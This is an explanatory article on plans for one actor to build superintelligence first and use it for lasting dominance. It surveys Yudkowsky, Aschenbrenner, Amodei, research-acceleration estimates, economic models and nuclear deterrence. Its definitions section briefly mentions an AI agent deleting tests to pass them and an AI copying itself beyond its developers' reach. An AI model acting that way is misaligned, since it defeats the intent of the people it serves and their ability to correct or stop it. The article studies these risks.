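# Plans to build advanced AI first and alone: how they would work, and what they risk for safety and cooperation

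## What it means to plan to build advanced AI first

Several researchers, company heads and government advisers have proposed that one actor should build advanced artificial intelligence before anyone else and use it to settle what happens next. The actor may be a small team, a company, a state or a closed alliance. These plans are unilateral because the actor would use the AI without the consent of the others affected. Writers on the future of AI had discussed such plans for at least a decade by 2024, when an advisory commission of the United States Congress recommended something close to one. Both supporters and critics compare them with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

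### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A chess program doesn't qualify, because it does only one task. A system would qualify if it could take over from a remote accountant, programmer or laboratory analyst with no more instruction than a new recruit gets. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single such system would outdo the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap between superintelligence and humans might be as wide as the gap between humans and fieldmice.

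AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so progress keeps speeding up. Suppose a company has a hundred thousand copies of its best model design the next one. If the next model is a better researcher, it will produce its own successor sooner, and each cycle will be shorter than the last until chips, electricity or ideas run out.

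Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a programmer who asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests wants the agent to fix the program. An agent that deletes the tests instead has followed the wording of the request but not its intention. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This could happen suddenly, if a system copied itself onto machines beyond its developers' reach, or gradually, if an army relied on AI for so many of its command decisions that switching the AI off would mean losing the war.

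The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. That is a high bar. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, points out in a 2025 examination of the argument for racing that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still could not keep the governments it wanted in power. A state that could disable every rival's nuclear forces without retaliation would come much closer to a decisive advantage.

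Lock-in means making a set of values, institutions or rulers very hard to change for a very long time. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who might refuse orders. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove that risk, and the regime might never end.

### The steps such plans share

Unilateral plans follow the same sequence. The actor first gains a lead over the next developer, in time or in measured capability. It turns that lead into dominance, usually military and economic. It then either stops the other projects, by force, threat or bargain, or expands so fast that what they do no longer matters. Finally, it decides who may build AI, on what terms, and under whose rules.

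Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, gave most of this sequence a name. Their paper, published in September 2025, sorts expert opinion into schools, one of which they call the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect the lead to come from automated research. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers no longer set the pace, and even shortages of chips or power may give way as AI designs better hardware. Progress compounds, so the gap between the leader and everyone else can only widen, and an actor that crosses the threshold slightly ahead ends up beyond reach. (Whether a real lead would behave like this is a large question of its own.)

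Dominance then comes from what such systems could invent and produce. Amadori and colleagues list new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliating, coordinated drone swarms, and automated industries whose output grows explosively. With these, the leader could forcibly shut down every other AI programme and make its position permanent. Some proponents leave out the use of force and picture a coalition of democracies that pulls ahead, then uses diplomatic pressure to bring others into a non-proliferation regime. Few of them confidently predict that the coalition will win. They treat China as a serious contender, and so present the race as something the democracies must attempt.

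The same paper describes two rival schools of thought. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" agree with believers in dominance about the speed and the stakes, but expect the developers to lose control of superintelligence, in which case nobody wins. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one country the means to prevail over all the rest. Anyone planning for dominance must therefore believe both that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful and that its operators could control it.

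Amadori and colleagues pieced the doctrine together from quotations, and not everyone they quote wants what it describes. They cite *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in support of both the dominance doctrine and, a few pages later, the extinction doctrine. They concede that the boundaries between doctrines are blurry and that many experts hedge. The founding texts give a better idea of what particular people have asked for.

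### Four versions

The starkest version gives the task to whichever technical team first has a powerful enough system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, set it out in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that the chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so about two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If the big developers all held back, they would only postpone the date. Building a weak and therefore safe system would not help either, since a less careful laboratory would build a dangerous one a few months later. He concludes that the first team must carry out a pivotal act, a single large action, taken with advanced AI, that ends the danger from all other AI projects.

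Yudkowsky's stock example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which AI systems run. He says he does not advocate this, and uses it to indicate roughly how powerful an AI the job would require. He adds that the acts he considers realistic are ones people will not discuss in public. He also did not think anyone was on course to succeed, and most of the essay lists reasons he expects alignment to fail on the first attempt that matters. The essay is best read as a statement of what survival would require, without favoring any nation or ideology. Yudkowsky later took a different position in public, calling for governments to shut down large-scale AI development altogether in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time*.

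The company version has no single manifesto. It appears in mission statements and investor material, some of which Amadori and colleagues collect. In an Anthropic pitch deck, the company predicted that those training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic, attributes the attitude behind such statements to a camp within the AI safety community that thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so its own group had better build it. None of these companies proposed to disarm its competitors or to govern anyone, and the pitch deck is a forecast about market position, written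 to raise money. The company version is a unilateral plan because it combines the aim of building superintelligence with the expectation that nobody will catch up. The companies have said much less about what would happen after that.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's alignment team, thought it absurd to leave building advanced AI to companies. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024, forecast that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027, according to Kannegieter's (2024) summary. In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a startup cannot keep out Chinese spies, and that no society should let a chief executive command what will at first be its most powerful weapon.

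Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive: the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it, and the open questions are how early it starts and how competently it is run. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he did not insist on nationalisation. The leading laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily, with funding from Congress, and move a few hundred core researchers to a secure site. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the essay, he proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China and others a deal rather than seek conquest. The United States would stay out of their affairs and give them a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. American military power would back the deal, as it has backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation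 Treaty. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the essay's forecasts for specific dates and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

Within six months, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had backed the idea. Its 2024 annual report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a programme might work, says that people in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay made the idea mainstream and the Commission made it a formal recommendation. The Commission's proposal was not binding, and it covered only the acquisition of AGI, with no plan for using AGI against rivals, no offer to them and no account of what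 the world should look like afterwards. A month after the recommendation, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the racing view was gaining influence but had not yet done much to change American military or industrial policy.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the alliance version in a few paragraphs of his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick, and the carrot would be a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to more and more countries in exchange for their support. The coalition's worst adversaries would become increasingly isolated until they were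 better off giving up the competition. If all went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have no rival.

Amodei offered this as his "current guess". He proposed no attack, allowed that the coalition's advantage might be only temporary, and said that balancing carrot and stick would require extraordinarily wise decisions. Still, the strategy succeeds when the adversaries stop competing because they cannot hope to win, and they have no say in it until then. Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the RAND Corporation also uses the word "entente", while others privately prefer "hegemony" or "crush China".

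These versions overlap. Aschenbrenner also wanted allies, and took the Quebec Agreement as a model. In that secret wartime pact, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their atomic research and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Amodei's coalition would depend on private companies, presumably including his own.

### The argument for going first

Behind the different versions lies a common argument, which one can set out as four premises:

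1. The first to arrive gains enormous power.
2. Others will build the technology anyway.
3. Some of them would use it worse, or build it less safely.
4. A leader can use its lead to be careful.

If all four hold, a responsible actor does more good by going first than by standing aside. Advocates seldom lay the argument out this way, but Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) contains all of its parts.

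The best concrete support for the claim that arriving first brings power is Aschenbrenner's comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's edge consisted of guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sights and sensors, all of which the Iraqis could have imagined. Aschenbrenner argues that if billions of automated scientists compressed a century of military research into less than ten years, a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was in 1991, and in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of months might be enough. He thinks even nuclear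 weapons would probably not protect the laggard, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The leader would also outproduce everyone else within a decade if automated labour raised its economic growth to tens of percent a year.

The claim that others will build advanced AI anyway rests partly on their access to the ingredients. Yudkowsky argues that chips are widespread and algorithms improve in public, which applies to any capable developer. Aschenbrenner, writing in 2024, focused on China. He wrote that Chinese firms could apparently already make chips of the generation that trained earlier frontier models, at two to three times the cost for the same performance, and that China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United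 States has in total. He thought China could steal the algorithms it lacked, since a spy could convey the essentials in an hour's call. He considered a treaty fanciful because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. The arms control of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by building a few more. But if a few months' head start on superintelligence decides everything, either side could win by cheating, and each knows that the other knows this. Amodei makes a similar claim about companies, writing that if one does not build advanced AI, "others will do so nearly as fast".

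The third premise combines two fears. The first is that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could police its population with obedient machines, detect disloyalty almost perfectly, and end the risk of coup or revolt. Aschenbrenner pointed to the Chinese Communist Party's record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong, and said he would rather not find out how it would behave with such power. He argued that free societies can notice their errors and try something else, which a locked-in dictatorship could not do, so his case did not depend on American values being correct. Amodei would not leave the outcome to luck, because he sees nothing in AI that naturally favours democracy, and two of its most likely uses, propaganda and surveillance, are tools of autocrats.

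The other fear is of careless developers, whatever their politics. In 2022 Yudkowsky named Facebook AI Research as a large lab whose leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. A government that had stolen a rival's model might also run its own intelligence explosion with fewer precautions to overtake that rival.

The last premise is that a large lead would make winning safer. Aschenbrenner argues that if a developer's measurements of alignment became ambiguous during an intelligence explosion, a two-year lead would let it stop for six months, or move much of its computing power from capabilities to alignment research, and still be ahead when it resumed. He calls this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. A developer with a two-month lead would have no such room and would almost certainly press on. On this view a close race is the most dangerous situation, so its defenders can consistently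 favour speed now and caution later.

Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of an American race to advanced AI tend to conflate: that AI capable of giving a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible; that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage; that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment; and that trying to get it is the country's best option even after rivals have reacted. People argue about the last claim and assume the other three. The last is also the easiest to mistake for a weaker claim, that America would beat China. Evidence that America would win does not by itself show that it should race, because a country can finish well ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

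### Competing to lead and planning to dominate

Most people who talk about winning in AI have no such plan. Mateusz found that for years the phrase "AI race" was at best ambiguous between ordinary economic competition and a contest for world domination. In 2020 a report from the House Committee on Armed Services urged the United States to win the AI race. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned senators that regulation could slow American industry and let China or someone else make faster progress. Neither statement implies that the loser would no longer matter. The claim that the winner could determine the world's future became prominent only in 2024, with the essays by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Even then, according to Katzke and Futerman, the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which it could do without racing to superintelligence.

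Aschenbrenner says it is highly desirable but not strictly necessary for democracies to lead in stealth or hypersonic missiles, because a country that falls behind in one technology can make up for it in others. Someone who thinks of AI in this way wants to be ahead but expects rivals to keep competing, whereas a plan to dominate depends on rivals becoming unable to compete. Katzke and Futerman argue that domination would require superintelligence to bring a very sudden leap in military capability, since rivals would keep pace with gradual improvement, and to defeat nuclear deterrents. If AI instead spreads through economies as electricity did, being first to develop it may matter less than using it well.

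China seems to be competing in AI rather than trying to build advanced AI first and alone. Mateusz concluded in early 2025 that the Communist Party treats AI as one major priority among many and cares mostly about particular applications. He also noted the journalist Garrison Lovely's complaint that the Commission had cited no evidence of a Chinese drive for AGI. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. American rhetoric is harder to classify. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Either statement could come from a government or company that wants a bigger share of a growing market, or from one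 that expects the market to have a single owner. Chip export controls and giant data centres fit both aims equally well, so a foreign government that sees them has to guess which aim is behind them.

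## How a lead could become lasting dominance

A lead in AI does not by itself give the leader power over others. A company whose chatbot is three months ahead of a competitor's may win some customers, but three months later the competitor will have one just as good. To make such a lead permanent, the leader would have to complete four steps: use AI to speed up AI research, widen the lead, turn it into weapons or economic or cyber power, and leave rivals unable to catch up.

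Each step has its own condition. Research has to keep producing advances as the easy discoveries run out. Rivals must not get the same speed-up soon afterwards. Factories, test ranges and armies have to be able to produce, test and use what the AI invents. And rivals must have no inexpensive way to inflict unbearable losses on an attacker. If one of these conditions fails, the leader may become rich and well armed without gaining lasting dominance over others.

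### AI that speeds up AI research

The first step has begun. Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

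The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model.

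These figures are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

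Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all centred on programming and mathematics. In these fields a computer can check the result, so companies can train models by trial and error. Models do worse where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Deciding which experiments are worth running is probably closer to that task than to writing code, and an intelligence explosion would need AI that can choose experiments as well as write code.

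It would also need research to stay productive. If a new model does research twice as fast as the last one, but the next improvement takes twice as much work to find, progress continues at the same speed. It accelerates only if AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Large gains may still be possible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that chip production and algorithms can both still improve by many orders of magnitude. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. One year of data is little to extrapolate from, especially since METR thinks that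 causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

### How far ahead the leaders are

If a developer and its rivals all speed up, its lead can stay the same in months but grow in capability. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and each doubles its pace at the same point on that path. The follower still reaches each later point three months after the leader, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time.

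The best public figures on leads concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to calculate how far these models trailed the best closed model available to the public. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity and found a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These figures don't measure one top company's lead over the next, which a plan to go first would depend on. They also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies have built but not released, so the gap between a leader's in-house models and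 those anyone can download is larger than these figures.

To see what such gaps might mean, one can translate them into METR's best-known measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If a follower is on the same trend, the leader's horizon exceeds the follower's by a factor of

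2^(lead in months ÷ 3.6).

If the leader can manage 27-hour tasks, a follower three months behind would manage tasks of about 15 hours, and one six and a half months behind would manage tasks of about 8 hours. The leader's tasks would be about 1.8 times as long as the follower's in the first case and about 3.5 times as long in the second.

The factors are fairly stable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That would put the factor for a three-month lead between 1.7 and 1.9. The horizons in hours are much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

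But a time horizon 1.8 or 3.5 times as long does not mean 1.8 or 3.5 times as much power. Equal multiples can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 50% success rate is also a poor guide to operations in which everything must work. A plan that needed twenty such tasks in a row to go right, with no chance to check and retry, would succeed about once in a million attempts. Time horizons also leave out how many copies of a model its owner can run, what machinery they control and whether anyone is trying to stop them. A country with 15-hour models and ten times as many chips might well be the stronger one.

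Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War, in which the winning side's technology was at least 20 years ahead. METR estimates that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic has doubled, so three months of progress there equal about six months at the old pace. For a three-month lead to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 80 times as fast as the old pace, in weapons as well as in software.

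### Whether the size of the gap decides

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that a lead in AI may bring dominance only if it is large enough. It describes AI as advancing through numbered capability levels. An actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but be unable to do much about one at level 29, so a country could build AGI first and gain very little. The paper argues that this is at least as plausible as what advocates of racing seem to assume, which is that at some level the leader gains a decisive advantage over anyone even one level behind.

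Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone can open up a large lead. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up with it, and followers can learn from the leader's models by copying their outputs or stealing the models. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that anyone could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, such as drones, and the supply of those is limited by how fast factories can make them.

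The two philosophers see better algorithms as an important possible exception, since they may not run into the same diminishing returns as computing power and data. If each new system could design still more efficient ways of training the next, large leads might open quickly. They consider this an open question.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Sytsma (2026) tries to work out when such a gap would grow. He defines this advantage as an early lead that compounds until nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter. It would give the leader the resources for dominance, but he says it would not amount to power over the follower, and he leaves open whether the leader could use those resources.

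His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Better AI is easier to put to use, wider use brings experience that improves the AI, and the income from both pays for more hardware. Meanwhile knowledge spreads, markets fill up and followers invest, so each gap also tends to close. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the core of the model (after the initial head start has faded) comes down to two equations:

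yearly change in quality gap = β × deployment gap − p × quality gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap − q × deployment gap

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, ρ is how strongly better AI widens its use, and p and q are the rates at which the two gaps close by themselves. For both gaps to grow at once, β × deployment gap must exceed p × quality gap, and ρ × quality gap must exceed q × deployment gap. Multiplying these two conditions together cancels the gaps and leaves

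βρ > pq.

In one of Sytsma's examples, progress stalls. With p and q at 0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another, p and q are 0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead keeps growing even though AI never speeds up its own research. In an intelligence explosion, p is negative, meaning that a quality gap widens by itself, and the lead grows whatever the other values are.

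A bloc cannot use more AI than it has chips to run, so scarce hardware at first holds the leader back. But if the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres faster than the follower can, the shortage becomes a barrier to the follower.

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition thousands of times, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The two blocs converged in a little over a fifth of the runs, almost regardless of the length of the head start. The head start had more effect on how far apart the blocs grew in the other runs. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and in 62% of runs with a 24-month one. At that ratio, a leader that put a tenth of its output into hardware would be spending ten times the follower's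 entire output. Of the runs that reached that ratio, 96% included an intelligence explosion, and those took about ten years on average.

These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose. He drew the rate at which a quality gap changes by itself evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about five runs in eight included an intelligence explosion from the start and were bound to diverge. More than half of the remaining runs converged. He let β and ρ range from 0 to 1 because, he says, nobody has any data on them. Many of the runs that diverged also ended with a modest gap. In those where the leader never reached the hundredfold mark, it ended up only about 30% richer than the follower on average.

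The upper limit of 0.5 concerns the point that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress currently doubles the effective computing power of AI every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4 to the rate. He also supposes that half of this gain would matter for the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of that half would last as a gap between the blocs after rivals had copied the rest. That gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down. Both the half and the quarter are assumptions. If rivals copied nearly everything, the figure would be close to zero.

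Sytsma also assumes that AI can completely replace human workers, that people can deploy it reliably, and that it stays under control. In an appendix, he relaxes the first assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. The model leaves out alliances and political reactions.

Sytsma let the follower intervene once the leader was five times richer, by restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and deployment. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the runs with one. Acting earlier raised that 12% to about 25%. A milder policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap in at most 19% of the runs without an intelligence explosion and 1% of those with one.

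If Sytsma is right, a narrow win could be enough for lasting dominance, provided the lead then compounds. That weakens the claim that a narrow winner gains little. But even in the explosive runs, the economic route took about a decade, which leaves rivals plenty of time to respond by non-economic means.

### Turning an advantage into a victory

Even if the gap widens, the leader still has to gain something from it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn argues that governments trying to win the AI race have skipped two stages. First, AI has to provide a specific competitive advantage. Second, there has to be a theory of victory, which explains how that advantage leads to triumph despite an adversary's efforts to prevent it.

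Lohn uses examples from chess, athletics, finance and cybersecurity to show that a lead in AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even harmful, depending on the contest. He expects some decisive advantages, but not many, because bottlenecks unrelated to AI will limit them, adversaries will take countermeasures, and the lead may be too small and too brief. His six theories of victory include cooperation, in which partners share the supply chain and the rewards; denial, in which a country keeps adversaries from reaching their goals; and dominance, in which the stronger side enforces its will and the weaker has little recourse. Lohn writes that dominance has been the main American approach. It is also the most demanding of the three, since a lead that lets a country protect its own networks against a rival's hackers may be far too small to let it give the rival orders.

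A lead in cyber power might not become lasting dominance. The political scientist James Fearon considers this case in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). If one side's AI could find every intruder in its own systems and also disable the enemy's command networks, its conventional forces would gain a great deal, at least in the short run. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. The damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or troops before the networks came back. If both sides had similar abilities, neither could be sure that its own systems would work when needed, which might make both more cautious.

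New weapons would take longer to develop and put into use. Fearon says an AI might have a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, but someone must still build the factories, settle thousands of small design questions and train an army to use the result. The people and organisations involved want different things and keep information to themselves. He suspects that AGI's biggest military effect may be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than any other's, and that this would depend more on the country's politics and institutions than on its AI.

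### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that even a huge lead would bring complete domination. Deterrence rests on a secure second strike, which Nikita Lalwani explained on the podcast 80,000 Hours as a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as both sides have this ability, striking first is suicidal.

Fearon argues that this would remain true even with superintelligence. In his view, nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population less than half the size of South Korea's and 7% of America's. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Now nobody dares to invade it, even though America has thousands more warheads. By the same logic, a country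 with a hundredfold economic lead, like the one Sytsma models, still could not march into a nuclear-armed rival's capital.

To escape this, the leader would need either to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly everything the rival fired back. Destroying them all would mean finding every submarine, mobile launcher, airborne bomber and hidden cache at the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together. The rival can make this harder by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or moving submarines to somewhere like Lake Baikal, where enemy hunters cannot follow. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception, among other things, and a weaker country could do the same. To get past missile defences,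 the rival could build manoeuvring missiles or smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leader's cities. Smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them.

Fearon admits that an AI capable of brainwashing generals and presidents would defeat these measures. But he objects that if one may assume AI has any power that physics allows, no policy makes sense, including racing, because nobody could trust even their own government with such an AI.

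Fearon's critics say his argument may fail if military technology advances too quickly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had perfected the intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could spread out its forces. In reality, technology moved slowly enough for each side to protect its ability to retaliate. If AI compressed decades of military research into a short time, the weaker side might not have time to build the decoys and submarines on which Fearon's argument depends.

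In the most concrete version of this worry, AI makes a disarming strike affordable for the leader. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, not physics, has always ruled out such a strike. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses the spending contest. But if AI did the design, testing and paperwork, the leader might make interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million per missile. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the leader's costs for military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and the rival would fall further behind with each new silo it dug.

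A tenfold cut in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the remaining costs of labour, materials and components would have to drop by another 70 to 80%. Pimpale believes that components could become much cheaper, citing a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. His plan also deals only with weapons that a rival launches from its own territory or the sea, so it would not stop a bomb that is already in a warehouse in Los Angeles.

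In a summary of the same podcast conversation, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two guests stress that a president would also have to order the firing of hundreds of nuclear weapons, trusting that untested systems would all work perfectly. They also note that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. But they think a fast enough advance in AI could create a dangerous period before rivals adapt.

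On balance, Fearon has the stronger argument about large, well-hidden arsenals, as long as their owners have several years to respond. He is less convincing if the whole transition takes months. His argument also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them on their behalf, and most countries have neither. A leader that could not subdue China or Russia might still be able to dominate almost everyone else. That would fall short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, though the dominated countries might see little difference.

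### Whether a small group could still do it

In the oldest version of the plan, a small technical team does the work, but such a team would now have trouble with nearly every step. For example, AI research needs enormous amounts of hardware. Sytsma reports that the world spent about $103 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. He also reports that data centres take up to five and a half years to build and chip factories up to six and a half, so even a group that suddenly became very rich could not build its own quickly.

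Staff numbers may matter less than they did. If AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, a few people could in principle do work that once took hundreds. But AI systems need chips to do that work. A small team could download an open-weight model three months behind the public frontier and use it to develop a successor, but the leading companies would be running far more copies of better models on the same problem. The team would fall further behind unless it made a discovery the others had missed, which could happen if algorithms turn out to matter much more than hardware. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment, so it evidently thinks that knowledge alone is useful to a competitor.

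The later steps are harder still, because a fleet of satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors require an industrial economy and a government's consent. A small group acting alone would have to rely on an attack that needed little more than computers, such as disabling all other AI projects by breaking into their networks, and would have to succeed before any state found out and intervened.

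A small group at the top of a large project would already have the chips, money and factories, provided by investors or taxpayers for other purposes. Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military official could create an AI workforce loyal to one person.

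## Using the advantage to stop every other project

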